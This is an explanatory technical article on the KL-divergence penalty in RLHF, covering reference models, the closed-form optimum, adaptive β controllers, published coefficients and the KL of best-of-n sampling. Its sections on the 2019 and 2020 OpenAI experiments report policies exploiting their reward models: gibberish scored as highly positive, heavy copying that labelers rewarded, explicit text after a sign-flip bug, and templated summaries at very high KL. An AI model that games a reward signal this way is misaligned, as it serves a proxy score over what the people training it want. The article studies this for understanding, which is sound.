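# KL budgets in RLHF: the fixed reference model and what reported KL values mean

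## What the KL penalty measures and what it does

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Engineers fit a separate reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then adjust the language model until its answers score well on that prediction. Because the reward model is only an approximation, a language model trained only to maximize this score can produce repetitive or nonsensical text that scores well but that nobody wants. Most RLHF systems therefore subtract a penalty from the score for moving away from an earlier version of the language model. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence, or KL), a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

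*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the version of the pipeline that became standard. The team started with GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in internet text. They fine-tuned it on sample answers that contractors wrote, using about 13,000 prompts, a step called instruction tuning or supervised fine-tuning. Contractors then ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt, and the team trained the reward model on these rankings, which covered 33,000 prompts. Finally, the instruction-tuned model answered prompts from a set of 31,000, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifted the model's probabilities towards high-scoring answers.

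This last step begins with two copies of the instruction-tuned model. Training changes one, the policy, while the other, the reference model, stays frozen and is used only to compute the probability of text the policy has just generated. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model but can also be a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning. The choice of reference affects what any KL value means, because a value of zero means the policy is identical to the reference, including any faults the reference has.

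### KL divergence, its unit and its direction

For a prompt x, the policy assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y, and the reference assigns its own probability, ref(y|x). The log-ratio of a response is ln π(y|x) − ln ref(y|x). It is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if training has made it less likely. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio over responses that the policy itself generates:

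KL(π || ref) = Σ π(y|x) · ln [ π(y|x) / ref(y|x) ], summed over all responses y

This average is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Exponentiating the KL gives the geometric mean, over responses sampled from the policy, of how many times as probable each response is under the policy as under the reference. This factor is about 2.7 at 1 nat, 150 at 5 nats and 22,000 at 10 nats.

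The order of the two distributions matters. KL(π || ref), the reverse KL, averages over the policy's responses, while KL(ref || π), the forward KL, averages over the reference model's. Lambert points out that KL does not meet the formal requirements of a distance, though people often call it one. The asymmetry is one reason. Suppose a policy stops producing responses that made up half of the reference model's probability and keeps the rest in their old proportions. The reverse KL is then only ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, but the forward KL is infinite because the reference model still produces responses that the policy never does.

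RLHF normally penalizes the reverse KL, which is convenient because the training loop already generates responses from the policy and only has to score them under both models. The penalty is large when the policy often produces text the reference model would rarely produce, but small when the policy only narrows its range of responses. A modest KL value therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy has kept the reference model's variety.

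The same literature also uses forward KL, which is a good reason to check the direction before comparing two values. Instruction tuning minimizes a forward KL, from the distribution of the training data to the model. Lambert also reports that Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) found that a fine-tuned model's loss of skill on older tasks closely followed its KL from the initial model (R² = 0.96). They averaged over the initial model's responses, so they measured a forward KL, which would not in general match the value an RLHF penalty gives for the same two models.

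Any reported KL value is also an average over some set of prompts. Shenfeld and his co-authors measured KL on prompts from the new task, and it still predicted how performance changed on old tasks. But a penalty on the training prompts does not by itself prevent losses elsewhere. Ouyang and colleagues used a KL penalty, but their models still did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including the reading-comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP. They greatly reduced these losses by adding a restraint separate from the KL penalty, mixing in updates on GPT-3's original pretraining data.

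### From tokens to whole responses

A language model generates a response one token at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

ln π(y|x) = Σ ln π(token t | x, tokens before t), summed over the positions t in the response

Under both the policy and the reference, the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The log-ratio of a response is therefore the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. Averaging over the policy's responses gives the chain rule for KL, which states that the divergence over whole responses equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token position. Ouyang and colleagues' formula penalizes the log-ratio of a complete response, while their text describes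 a penalty at each token, and by the chain rule these are the same penalty.

Sequence-level KL (the value for whole responses) tends to grow with length because none of the terms in the expected sum can be negative. If the two models differ by an average of 0.02 nats per token, a 50-token answer accumulates 1 nat and a 1,000-token answer accumulates 20. Per-token KL, which divides by the number of tokens, is 0.02 in both cases. So if a policy learns to write longer answers, its sequence-level KL can rise while its per-token KL stays flat. Sequence-level KL need not grow in proportion to length, since the policy and the reference may differ a lot in how they open an answer but hardly at all in how they finish a sentence.

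The log-ratio of a single sampled response can be negative, even though the KL, which is the average over all possible responses, cannot. Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so a logged KL is an estimate from samples, and its value depends on the formula used. The estimators that come with the GRPO algorithm are the main example.

### The objective and its optimum

RLHF with a KL penalty maximizes

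E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π || ref)

where r is the reward model's score, E is the average over the policy's responses, and β is the KL coefficient, a number that the engineers choose. A larger β keeps the policy nearer to the reference, and a smaller one leaves it freer to pursue reward.

With β at zero, the best policy puts all its probability on the single response with the highest reward, or divides it among several if they tie. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They distinguish it from the problems caused by a flawed reward model or poor exploration, because it would occur even with a perfect reward and a perfect search. They argue that a full distribution is useful even for tasks such as translation, where a single best answer might seem enough, because it also carries information about the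 model's uncertainty and because a language model's single most probable output is often a poor one.

With β above zero the optimum has a simple closed form, and the derivation takes only a few lines. For one prompt (leaving x out of the notation), write both terms as a single sum over responses and take out a factor of −β:

E[r] − β · KL(π || ref) = −β · Σ π(y) · ln [ π(y) / ( ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ) ]

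The sum looks almost like a KL divergence from π to the quantity ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). That quantity does not add up to one over all responses, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Dividing by its total, Z = Σ ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), makes it one:

opt(y) = ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting this into the sum gives

E[r] − β · KL(π || ref) = −β · KL(π || opt) + β · ln Z

The term β · ln Z does not depend on the policy. The other term reaches its maximum, zero, exactly when π equals opt. So the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one.

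This last line contains two reverse KLs that are easy to mix up. KL(π || ref) is the penalty, which starts at zero and normally rises during training. KL(π || opt) measures how far the policy still is from its target, and it falls when training succeeds. "The KL" in a paper or training log nearly always means the divergence from the reference.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. The most likely response, A, is the lowest-scoring one, and the reference model's average reward is 0.70.

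When β is 1, the multipliers exp(r/β) are 1, 2.718 and 7.389. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these gives weights of 0.5, 0.815 and 1.478. Dividing the weights by their sum, Z = 2.793, gives the optimal policy's probabilities, 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The KL from the reference is the average log-ratio under these probabilities. A contributes −0.184, B −0.008 and C +0.515, for a total of 0.32 nats. The other rows of the table come from the same calculation.

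| β | Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected reward | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (reference) | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.33, 0.32, 0.35 | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.80 | 1.76 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | 0.001, 0.03, 0.97 | 1.97 | 1.47 |
| approaching 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 2.00 | 1.61 |

Halving β from 1 to 0.5 nearly triples the KL, so β is not a distance, or even proportional to one. The KL cannot exceed 1.61 nats at any β, because at the extreme the policy always answers C, whose probability rises from 0.2 to 1, and ln(1/0.2) is 1.61. This maximum is low because C was already fairly common under the reference. For real text the maximum is usually much higher. If the highest-scoring response were one particular 100-token answer, with a typical probability of one third per token under the reference, the maximum would be about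 110 nats.

The example also shows why the penalty prevents collapse. At β = 1, a policy that always answers C has an objective value of 2 − 1.61 = 0.39, which is lower than the 0.70 for the unchanged reference and the 1.03 for the optimal mixture.

The forward and reverse KL differ more as the policy moves further from the reference model. At β = 1 the forward KL is 0.33 nats, almost the same as the reverse KL. At β = 0.5 the forward KL is 1.21 nats and the reverse KL is 0.92. As β approaches zero, the forward KL grows without limit while the reverse KL approaches 1.61.

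### The optimum as a Bayesian update

The formula for the optimum has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and rescales the result to give a posterior probability. Korbak and colleagues argue that this is the better way to understand RLHF with a KL penalty. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence from the reward, and the optimal policy is the posterior. Reinforcement learning then amounts to variational inference, which approximates a posterior by searching a restricted family of distributions for the member closest to it in KL. Here, that family is the set of distributions the network can represent.

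The way reward models are trained makes the analogy fairly concrete. In Ouyang and colleagues' setup, the difference between two rewards represents the log odds that a labeler prefers one response to the other. In the worked example, C scores one point above B, so the predicted odds that a labeler prefers C are 2.7 to 1, or a probability of about 73%. The reference model's odds of C to B are 2 to 3. Multiplying the two gives 1.8 to 1, the ratio of C to B in the optimal policy at β = 1. A smaller β counts the same evidence more than once. Setting β = 0.5 squares the preference odds, and β = 0.1 raises them to the tenth power, as though ten independent labelers had each given the same verdict.

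If the reference model gives a response zero probability, the optimal policy does too, because the response's weight is zero times exp(r/β), however high the reward r. Placing any probability on such a response would make the reverse KL infinite. Similarly, in Bayesian updating, a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. Lambert's lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, based on the textbook, describes the optimum as a tilted version of the reference that stays inside the reference's support, the set of responses to which it gives nonzero probability.

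Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero to anything, so a large enough reward can usually make up for a very low reference probability. Suppose the reference gives one response a millionth of the probability of another. For the two to be equally likely under the optimal policy, the rare one needs a reward that is higher by β · ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8β. With β at 0.1, this is a fairly small gap of about 1.4, which corresponds to a labeler preferring the rare response 80% of the time. The more serious obstacle may be that the policy learns only from responses it generates during training, and a response this rare may never come up.

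Korbak and colleagues go further and suggest that reinforcement learning is the wrong formal framework for this kind of training. They argue that reward maximization without a KL term leads to collapse, while some methods that minimize a divergence and are not equivalent to reinforcement learning work about as well as RLHF. They therefore attribute RLHF's success to the divergence term. The algebra behind the Bayesian reading is exact whether or not that argument is right. But the analysis takes the reward model as given, so the posterior is only as good as the reward model. The KL penalty limits how much the reward model's mistakes count but doesn't correct them. Korbak and colleagues also concede that their view offers little guidance on settings such as β, which engineers have to choose.

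### Penalty, constraint and budget

To get a policy that scores well and stays close to the reference, we can either penalize divergence with a weight β or maximize reward subject to a fixed limit on KL. The two approaches are equivalent at the optimum. Each β implies a KL, and as long as the responses differ in reward, each achievable KL implies a β. In the example, a limit of half a nat corresponds to a β of about 0.78 and an expected reward of about 1.5.

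Lambert uses the phrase "KL budget" for the second way of looking at it, and writes that much of the study of RLHF training concerns how to use a given budget, measured from the initial model. At the optimum, a small increase in KL raises reward by β times that increase; if it raised reward by more, the policy could improve its objective by moving further. In the example, going from β = 1 to β = 0.5 adds 0.59 nats of KL and 0.41 of reward, or about 0.7 per nat. Going from β = 0.25 to the ceiling adds only about 0.2 per nat. These diminishing returns arise even though the example assumes the rewards are correct. Overoptimization, where the reward model's score keeps rising while the real quality falls, is an additional problem.

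A KL budget makes runs easier to compare than a fixed β does. Doubling all the rewards in the example, to 0, 2 and 4, while leaving β at 1 doesn't change which responses are better, but it raises the KL at the optimum from 0.32 to 0.92 nats, because only the ratio r/β enters the formula. (Adding a constant to every reward has no effect, as it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled.) Two teams that both report β = 0.1 with different reward models may therefore have allowed very different amounts of movement from the reference model. A KL value in nats does not depend on the reward scale in this way.

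This describes the optimum, but real training usually stops somewhere else. The policy starts at a KL of zero and moves away from the reference model at a rate that depends on the learning rate, the number of updates and the noise in the samples. A run that ends early may have a much lower KL than its β would eventually allow, so the KL has to be measured and can't be inferred from β alone. Lambert notes that practitioners watch the KL curve during training and that a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. Another option is to set a target KL and have a controller adjust β towards it, as OpenAI did in its 2019 experiments, although later practice mostly went back to a small fixed β.

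### The fixed reference and PPO's recent policy

PPO has its own limit on how far the policy can move, which is easy to confuse with the KL penalty. The current policy generates a batch of responses, and training then takes one or more gradient steps on them. At each step, PPO computes the ratio of each token's probability under the policy being trained to its probability under the policy that generated the batch. Once that ratio moves outside a narrow band around 1 in the direction the reward favours, the token stops contributing to the update. Lambert explains that this limit is meant to keep training stable, because the batch comes from a slightly older policy and becomes a poor guide if the new policy changes too much in a single update.

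PPO replaces the older policy in this ratio with every new batch, so the limit applies to each update, not to the total change. For example, with a band from 0.8 to 1.2, a token whose probability starts at 0.02 and rises by 20% in each of twenty batches ends at 0.77 without the ratio ever leaving the band. Its log-ratio against the frozen reference is then about 3.6 nats. The KL penalty reflects the full change because the reference stays fixed.

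InstructGPT's training used PPO and the KL penalty together, and many later systems did the same. Manning, the publisher of Lambert's textbook, calls this combination "double regularization" in its summary of the reinforcement learning chapter. It adds that in typical language-model training, with one gradient step per batch, PPO's limit often does little and the KL penalty dominates. On the first step after a new batch, the current policy is identical to the one that generated the batch, so every ratio is exactly 1 and there is nothing to limit. A system that uses both methods can report divergence from the recent policy and from the fixed reference, but only the divergence from the reference measures the KL budget. The divergence from the recent policy may stay tiny throughout a run even if the policy moves far from the reference.

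## OpenAI's GPT-2 experiments of 2019 and the target KL

Engineers can set a KL budget before training starts. OpenAI did this for some tasks in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), which Lambert describes as the first RLHF paper on language models. The researchers chose a target KL in nats for GPT-2 and used a simple feedback rule to adjust β and keep the policy's KL near that target.

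### A precursor in music

The penalty is older than GPT-2. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, trained a small recurrent network to predict the next note in melodies from 30,000 songs. They then used reinforcement learning to make its tunes follow rules from a textbook on composition, while a frozen copy of the network served as the reference. Their objective was

E[r] / c − KL(π || ref)

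Multiplying this by c gives E[r] − c · KL(π || ref), so c has the same role as β. They set c to 0.5 for melodies, because they thought that value produced the best-sounding tunes, and to 2.85 in a second experiment on drug-like molecules.

For comparison, they trained another network on the music rules alone. The frozen copy gave this network's notes an average log-probability of −3.65, or a probability of about 0.026 per note. Random choice among the 38 available actions would give the same probability, so the network had kept almost nothing it had learned from the songs. The networks with a reference kept more and still followed most of the rules. For example, the share of notes in excessively repeated runs fell from 63% to almost zero.

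### GPT-2 and its four tasks

Ziegler and colleagues used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In two of their tasks, the model read an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from a book and wrote the next 24 tokens. Labelers favored happy continuations in one task and vividly descriptive ones in the other. In the remaining tasks, the model summarized Reddit posts and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail in up to 75 tokens. In every task, labelers picked the best of four responses, and the team trained a reward model on their choices.

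The reference was a version of GPT-2 that had not been instruction-tuned. For the book excerpts it had been trained further on books, and for most of the summary runs it was plain GPT-2. The team also lowered the reference's sampling temperature to 0.7 (0.5 for news), which concentrates probability on the likelier tokens. They built this change into the reference, so a KL of zero meant the policy matched the sharpened model. The same policy would have had a different KL if measured against GPT-2 at its normal temperature.

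The team put the penalty inside the reward. PPO maximized

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · ln [ π(y|x) / ref(y|x) ]

which averages out to the regularized objective of the previous section. If the policy was 20 times as likely as the reference to give some response, that response lost about 3β of reward, because ln 20 is 3.0.

Ziegler and colleagues used the KL penalty because it rewards variety and keeps the policy within the range of text where the reward model is reliable. On the book excerpts, the penalty was also part of the task definition, since the labelers judged only style and the team relied on the reference model to keep the text coherent and on topic. The size of the KL budget therefore partly determined what counted as a good answer.

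### What happened without the penalty

The team tested the penalty without human labelers. They trained a classifier on Amazon reviews to distinguish positive text from negative and used its log odds as the reward. Without the penalty, GPT-2 produced gibberish, mostly strings of words like "easily" and "instantly" that hardly changed from one prompt to the next. The classifier still gave this text an average score of about 8, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability that the text was positive.

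OpenAI also tried replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's output is. This again produced gibberish with the same average score. An entropy bonus encourages variety but, unlike the reference model, contains no information about which text is natural.

In runs with a smaller GPT-2 of 124 million parameters, intermediate settings gave a gradual trade-off, with policies further from the reference earning more reward and producing less natural text. Because the reward function was known, the team could also estimate the best possible reward at a given KL by drawing many continuations from the reference and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After 2 million training continuations, the number used in the main experiments, PPO's reward was still well below this optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap. Two policies at the same KL can therefore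 differ a lot in reward. The estimate was impractical at larger KL values because the number of samples required grows roughly exponentially with the KL.

The trained summarization models mostly copied, lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news. Labelers preferred their summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labelers were using copying as a quick check on accuracy, in which case the reward model had learned to reward copying rather than good summarization. The KL penalty did not prevent the copying. Plain GPT-2 already copied some of the time, so the policy could copy more without producing text that was very unlikely under the reference model.

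A starker example came from a bug in a code change, which reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Reversing the reward alone would normally have produced incoherent text, but with both reversed, training still held the model near natural language and its output stayed fluent. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write nothing else. The team was asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

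### The seed problem and the controller

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with a fixed β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values. The seed determines the chance elements of a run, such as which tokens the model samples. These differences made comparisons between runs unreliable, because a policy can usually earn more reward by moving further from the reference. A run with more human labels might earn more reward than another because of the labels, or only because it had drifted further.

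Their solution was to hold the KL steady and let β vary. After measuring the current KL, they computed

error = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

Suppose the target is 6 nats and the measured KL is 9. The relative error is 0.5, which the limit cuts to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. If the KL stays that high, β doubles in about 35 steps. A reading of 6.6 nats gives an error of 0.1 and a rise of 1%, while a reading of 60 gives the same 2% rise as a reading of 9. Each reading is an estimate from a batch of samples, so the limit keeps one odd batch from moving β very far.

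Each step multiplies the previous β, so small errors add up and β settles only when the KL is close to the target. In the terms of the previous section, the controller adjusts β toward the penalty weight that matches a given constraint. A run on the book excerpts had about 1,950 batches, which gives β plenty of time to adjust. The starting value of β still matters early in the run. The KL begins at zero, far below any target, so β falls by 2% a step at first. If the policy took 100 steps to reach its target, β would have fallen to about 13% of its initial value by then.

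The team used these settings:

| Task | Setting | Target per token, over 24 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive continuations | target of 6 nats | 0.25 nats |
| Happy continuations | target of 10 nats | 0.42 nats |
| Classifier as reward, 124M model | target of 8 nats | 0.33 nats |
| News summaries | fixed β of 0.1 | – |
| Reddit summaries | fixed β of 0.03 | – |

At 6 nats, a typical response from the policy is about 400 times as likely under the policy as under the reference. The targets are averages over prompts, so the controller could hold a run at 6 nats while the KL was well above that on some prompts and well below it on others.

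Lambert traces the idea to the 2017 PPO paper, which included a variant that doubled or halved a KL coefficient to keep the divergence near a target. That variant measured divergence from the recent policy, whereas Ziegler and colleagues measured it from a fixed reference. Other researchers adopted their rule. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) generally uses a multiplier of 0.2 instead of 0.1, so β can change by up to 4% a step and double in about 18 steps.

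Adaptive coefficients are still in use. *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) used PPO with an initial coefficient of 0.5 and a target KL of 3, for answers of up to 200 tokens. If that target applies to whole responses, it allows 0.015 nats per token for a full-length answer, far less than the 0.25 in the GPT-2 experiments.

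*Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) describes a coarser rule for training with GRPO. It multiplies β by 1.5 when the KL is more than 20% above target and divides it by 1.5 when the KL is more than 20% below, keeping β between 0.02 and 0.15. Five increases take β from the bottom of this range to the top. Once β reaches 0.15, the rule can't raise it further, even if the KL keeps rising. The target is 0.03, probably an average per token, as is usual with GRPO. If so, it would come to 6 nats over a 200-token answer.

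### Back to a fixed β

These are exceptions. Lambert writes that practice has returned to a small constant β, and that many recipes for reasoning models have no KL term. He notes that TRL, a widely used open-source library for this kind of training, still had an adaptive controller in version 0.11.4 but that a later rewrite removed it. Open-instruct, the Allen Institute for AI's training code, now uses a constant β of 0.05.

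For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02. Of the values they tried, 0 and 2 both worked poorly, and about 0.01 to 0.02 worked best. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) uses 0.01 for the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and 0.005 for those with 34 and 70 billion. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework that simulates human feedback with language models, uses a fixed β rather than an adaptive one, set to 0.02 with human feedback and 0.002 with simulated feedback.

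The coefficient β can also follow a schedule. *Baichuan 2* (2023) started it at 0.2 and let it decay to 0.005 over 350 iterations. This keeps the policy close to the reference early on and reduces the weight of the KL penalty fortyfold by the end. Unlike a controller, the schedule does not respond to the measured KL.

### When to stop

A fixed β doesn't set how far the policy will have moved by the end of a run. Engineers can use a target KL as a stopping rule by logging the KL during training and keeping the last checkpoint below the target. This needs no controller, but it won't generally produce the same policy as a controller would. With a target of 6 nats, the stopping rule keeps a policy that has only just reached 6 nats, whereas a controller continues training at about that KL. The experiments with the 124M model suggest that this extra training helps, because longer runs got closer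 to the best reward available at a given KL.

In some PPO code, "target KL" instead limits divergence from the recent policy within a single batch. When the KL reaches that limit, updates on the batch stop and training continues with the next one.

Other teams chose their stopping point by the quality of the output. Meta's team trained the *Llama 2* models for 200 to 400 iterations and used evaluations on held-out prompts to decide when to stop. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) trained on preferences from a language model instead of from people. They picked four checkpoints with high rewards, then chose among them using another model's judgements and a manual check of a dozen examples. Under either procedure, the final KL is a by-product that depends on both β and the stopping point. OpenAI's 2022 study found that the KL penalty itself acts much like early stopping.

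### Why published coefficients are not comparable

The settings from these projects look as if they belonged on one scale:

| Project | β | What affects its meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | 0.03 and 0.1 | Reward has variance 1 on the reference model's responses |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 0.02 | Reward shifted so that the contractors' sample answers average 0 |
| *Llama 2* | 0.005 and 0.01 | Reward whitened (rescaled to a standard mean and spread) |
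| *AlpacaFarm* | 0.002 and 0.02 | Different rewards for simulated and human feedback |
| *Baichuan 2* | 0.2 falling to 0.005 | Changes during the run |
| Lee and colleagues | 0.05 | Reward multiplied by 0.95 |
| Open-instruct, according to Lambert | 0.05 | Penalty in the loss instead of the reward |

The main difficulty is the reward scale, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β. Jaques and colleagues gave a penalty of −100 each time their network repeated a note excessively. With c at 0.5, each penalty was equivalent to 200 nats of log-probability. If rewards varied by only about one point, the same coefficient would keep the network much closer to the reference model.

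Normalizing the reward helps keep the effective strength of the KL penalty consistent, and several teams did it partly for this reason. Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model 19 times during some runs, and without normalization each retraining could have changed the penalty's effective strength. Meta's team wrote that whitening helped to balance the reward against the KL term. But setting the variance to 1 doesn't fully standardize the penalty's strength. Part of the variance comes from differences between prompts, since some prompts get better answers than others, and these differences don't affect the optimal policy. Only differences between responses to the same prompt affect it, and their size can vary even when the total variance is fixed.

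The effect of β also depends on which responses are used to normalize the rewards. Ziegler and colleagues used the frozen model's responses, which do not change. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* standardized rewards within each batch. If the policy's responses become more alike and the spread of raw rewards halves, batch standardization doubles the weight of each point of raw reward. This is equivalent to halving β, although the logged coefficient stays the same.

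Some objectives also define β differently. Lee and colleagues maximized

(1 − β) · E[r] − β · KL(π || ref)

Dividing by 1 − β gives the equivalent coefficient in the usual formula, β/(1 − β). At their setting of 0.05 this is 0.053, a negligible difference, but at 0.5 it is 1. Moving the penalty from the reward to the loss also changes the training updates. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses both arrangements, with 0.05 for most of its PPO runs and 0.1 for a GRPO run, and warns that the two values are not directly comparable.

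Even with identical formulas and reward scales, the best β depends on how reliable the reward model is. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), lowering β caused large drops in overall performance with a 13-billion-parameter reward model, but a 70-billion-parameter reward model gave better results at a smaller β. The best β also depended on the test. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 judges the answers, the lowest β gave the best score, probably because the reward models were trained on GPT-4's preferences.

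The smallest coefficients are probably weak predictors of where training ended. With β at 0.005, one extra point of reward offsets 200 nats of log-probability at the optimum. A few hundred iterations are unlikely to take a policy that far, so the learning rate and the stopping point may have limited the KL more than β did.

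## OpenAI's 2020 summarization study and the KL of best-of-n

A KL coefficient is easier to interpret next to the KL that the run reached. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports both for six PPO policies. It also lists KL values for ten best-of-n policies, which involved no reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one becomes the output. The team measured the KL of the PPO policies but calculated that of the best-of-n policies from n alone, as ln n − (n − 1)/n.

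### Six PPO policies and ten best-of-n policies

The team returned to summarizing Reddit posts, one of OpenAI's tasks from 2019, with models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned these models on summaries of 24 to 48 tokens that the posters had written, and used the fine-tuned model as the reference. The penalty had the same form as in 2019, with a fixed β.

| Policy size | Reward model | β | Measured KL (nats) |
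|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | First version | 0.35 | 1.8 |
| 1.3B | Third version | 0.10 | 3.8 |
| 1.3B | Third version | 0.07 | 9.4 |
| 1.3B | Third version | 0.05 | 19.0 |
| 1.3B | Final version, 1.3B | 0.05 | 18.0 |
| 6.7B | Final version, 6.7B | 0.05 | 14.0 |

The three runs against the third reward model also share a starting model, so comparing them isolates the effect of β fairly well. Halving β from 0.10 to 0.05 multiplied the KL by five. With β fixed at 0.05, the KL still ranged from 14 to 19 nats, depending on the reward model and the size of the policy. For summaries of at most 48 tokens, 19 nats is at least 0.4 nats per token, about the same as the 2019 target for happy continuations.

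All ten best-of-n policies used 1.3B models. Their calculated KL was 1.2 nats for n = 8, 3.2 for n = 63 and n = 64, 3.9 for n = 128, 4.5 for n = 256 and 5.2 for n = 512. The three policies with n = 8 used three different fine-tuned models but had the same KL.

### Human preference as the KL rises

Summary quality clearly improved at a KL of 14 or 18 nats. Labelers preferred the final 1.3B policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a fine-tuned model ten times larger. They preferred the 6.7B policy's summaries about 65% of the time, even after a correction for summary length. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) later rebuilt the pipeline with open models and also found gains that grew with model size. The heavy copying seen in 2019 did not recur. Word-pair overlap between summary and post was 53% for the 1.3B policy, 46% for the 6.7B policy and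 49% for both reference models.

Stiennon and colleagues then optimized much further, training a series of PPO policies with different values of β against the third reward model. Labelers compared the results with human-written summaries. The summaries improved at first as the policies moved away from the reference. Further out, human preference fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the two became anti-correlated, so that a higher score went with a worse summary. Lambert describes this effect, called overoptimization, with a curve of the same shape.

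The policy furthest from the reference had a KL of 250. Its summaries follow a single template whatever the post is about: someone "stubbornly postponees" something, this is "negatively effecting" some kind of progress, and the text ends with "pls halp". They still convey the rough gist of the post. If these summaries ran to the 48-token limit, the KL averaged more than 5 nats per token, so each token was typically about 180 times as likely under the policy as under the reference.

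The KL at which quality starts to fall depends on what the policy is optimizing, so the curve doesn't show what KL is safe for other projects. In the same study, the team also used best-of-n to maximize ROUGE, an automatic score for word overlap with a human-written summary. Human preference peaked at a smaller n and at a much lower level than it did with the reward models, although the calculated KL at any given n was the same.

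The team also compared PPO with best-of-n. At the same average reward, labelers judged the two methods' summaries to be about equally good, but the PPO policy had the higher KL. OpenAI's 2022 study examined this comparison in much more detail. Interpreting it requires knowing where the best-of-n KL values come from.

### Deriving the formula

We assume that, for a given prompt, no two responses have the same reward and each response has a negligible probability. A response's rank u is the probability that a new sample from the reference model would have a lower reward. A response with u = 0.9 has a higher reward than 90% of the reference model's output.

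The rank of one draw from the reference is uniform between 0 and 1, because a fraction u of draws falls below rank u by definition. The best of n draws has a rank below u only if all n draws do. The draws are independent, so

P(best of n has a rank below u) = uⁿ

Differentiating gives the density of the winner's rank, n · uⁿ⁻¹. The reference's density is 1 at every rank, so best-of-n multiplies the likelihood of a response at rank u by n · uⁿ⁻¹, which is at most n. With n = 4, a response at the median becomes half as likely, one at the 90th percentile 2.9 times as likely, and the best response 4 times as likely.

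The log-ratio is the logarithm of that factor:

ln n + (n − 1) · ln u

To get the KL, average this over the responses that best-of-n produces. Only ln u varies, and its average is the integral of n · uⁿ⁻¹ · ln u from 0 to 1. Integrating by parts leaves minus the integral of uⁿ⁻¹, which is −1/n. Therefore

KL(best-of-n || ref) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The table also includes the forward KL and the win rate, which is how often the best-of-n response outscores a single draw from the reference. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives the forward KL as n − 1 − ln n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, explain why the win rate is n/(n + 1). Each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to score highest, and n of them belong to best-of-n.

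| n | KL from the reference (nats) | Forward KL (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 67% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.61 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 12.2 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 58.8 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 992 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 59,988 | 99.998% |

For large n, the KL is close to ln n − 1, so each additional nat takes about 2.7 times as many samples. Stiennon and colleagues went up to n = 2,048 in their tests of ROUGE and the reward models, which is only 6.6 nats. Matching the 18 nats of their final 1.3B policy would take about 180 million samples per prompt, and matching the overoptimized policy at 250 nats would take about 10^109. In practice, best-of-n covers only the low end of PPO's KL range.

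The forward KL rises far more steeply because best-of-n makes ordinary responses extremely unlikely. At n = 64, a response at the median becomes less likely by a factor of about 10¹⁷. This adds little to the reverse KL but a lot to the forward KL, which averages over the reference's responses, half of which lie below the median.

### Why length and the reward model drop out

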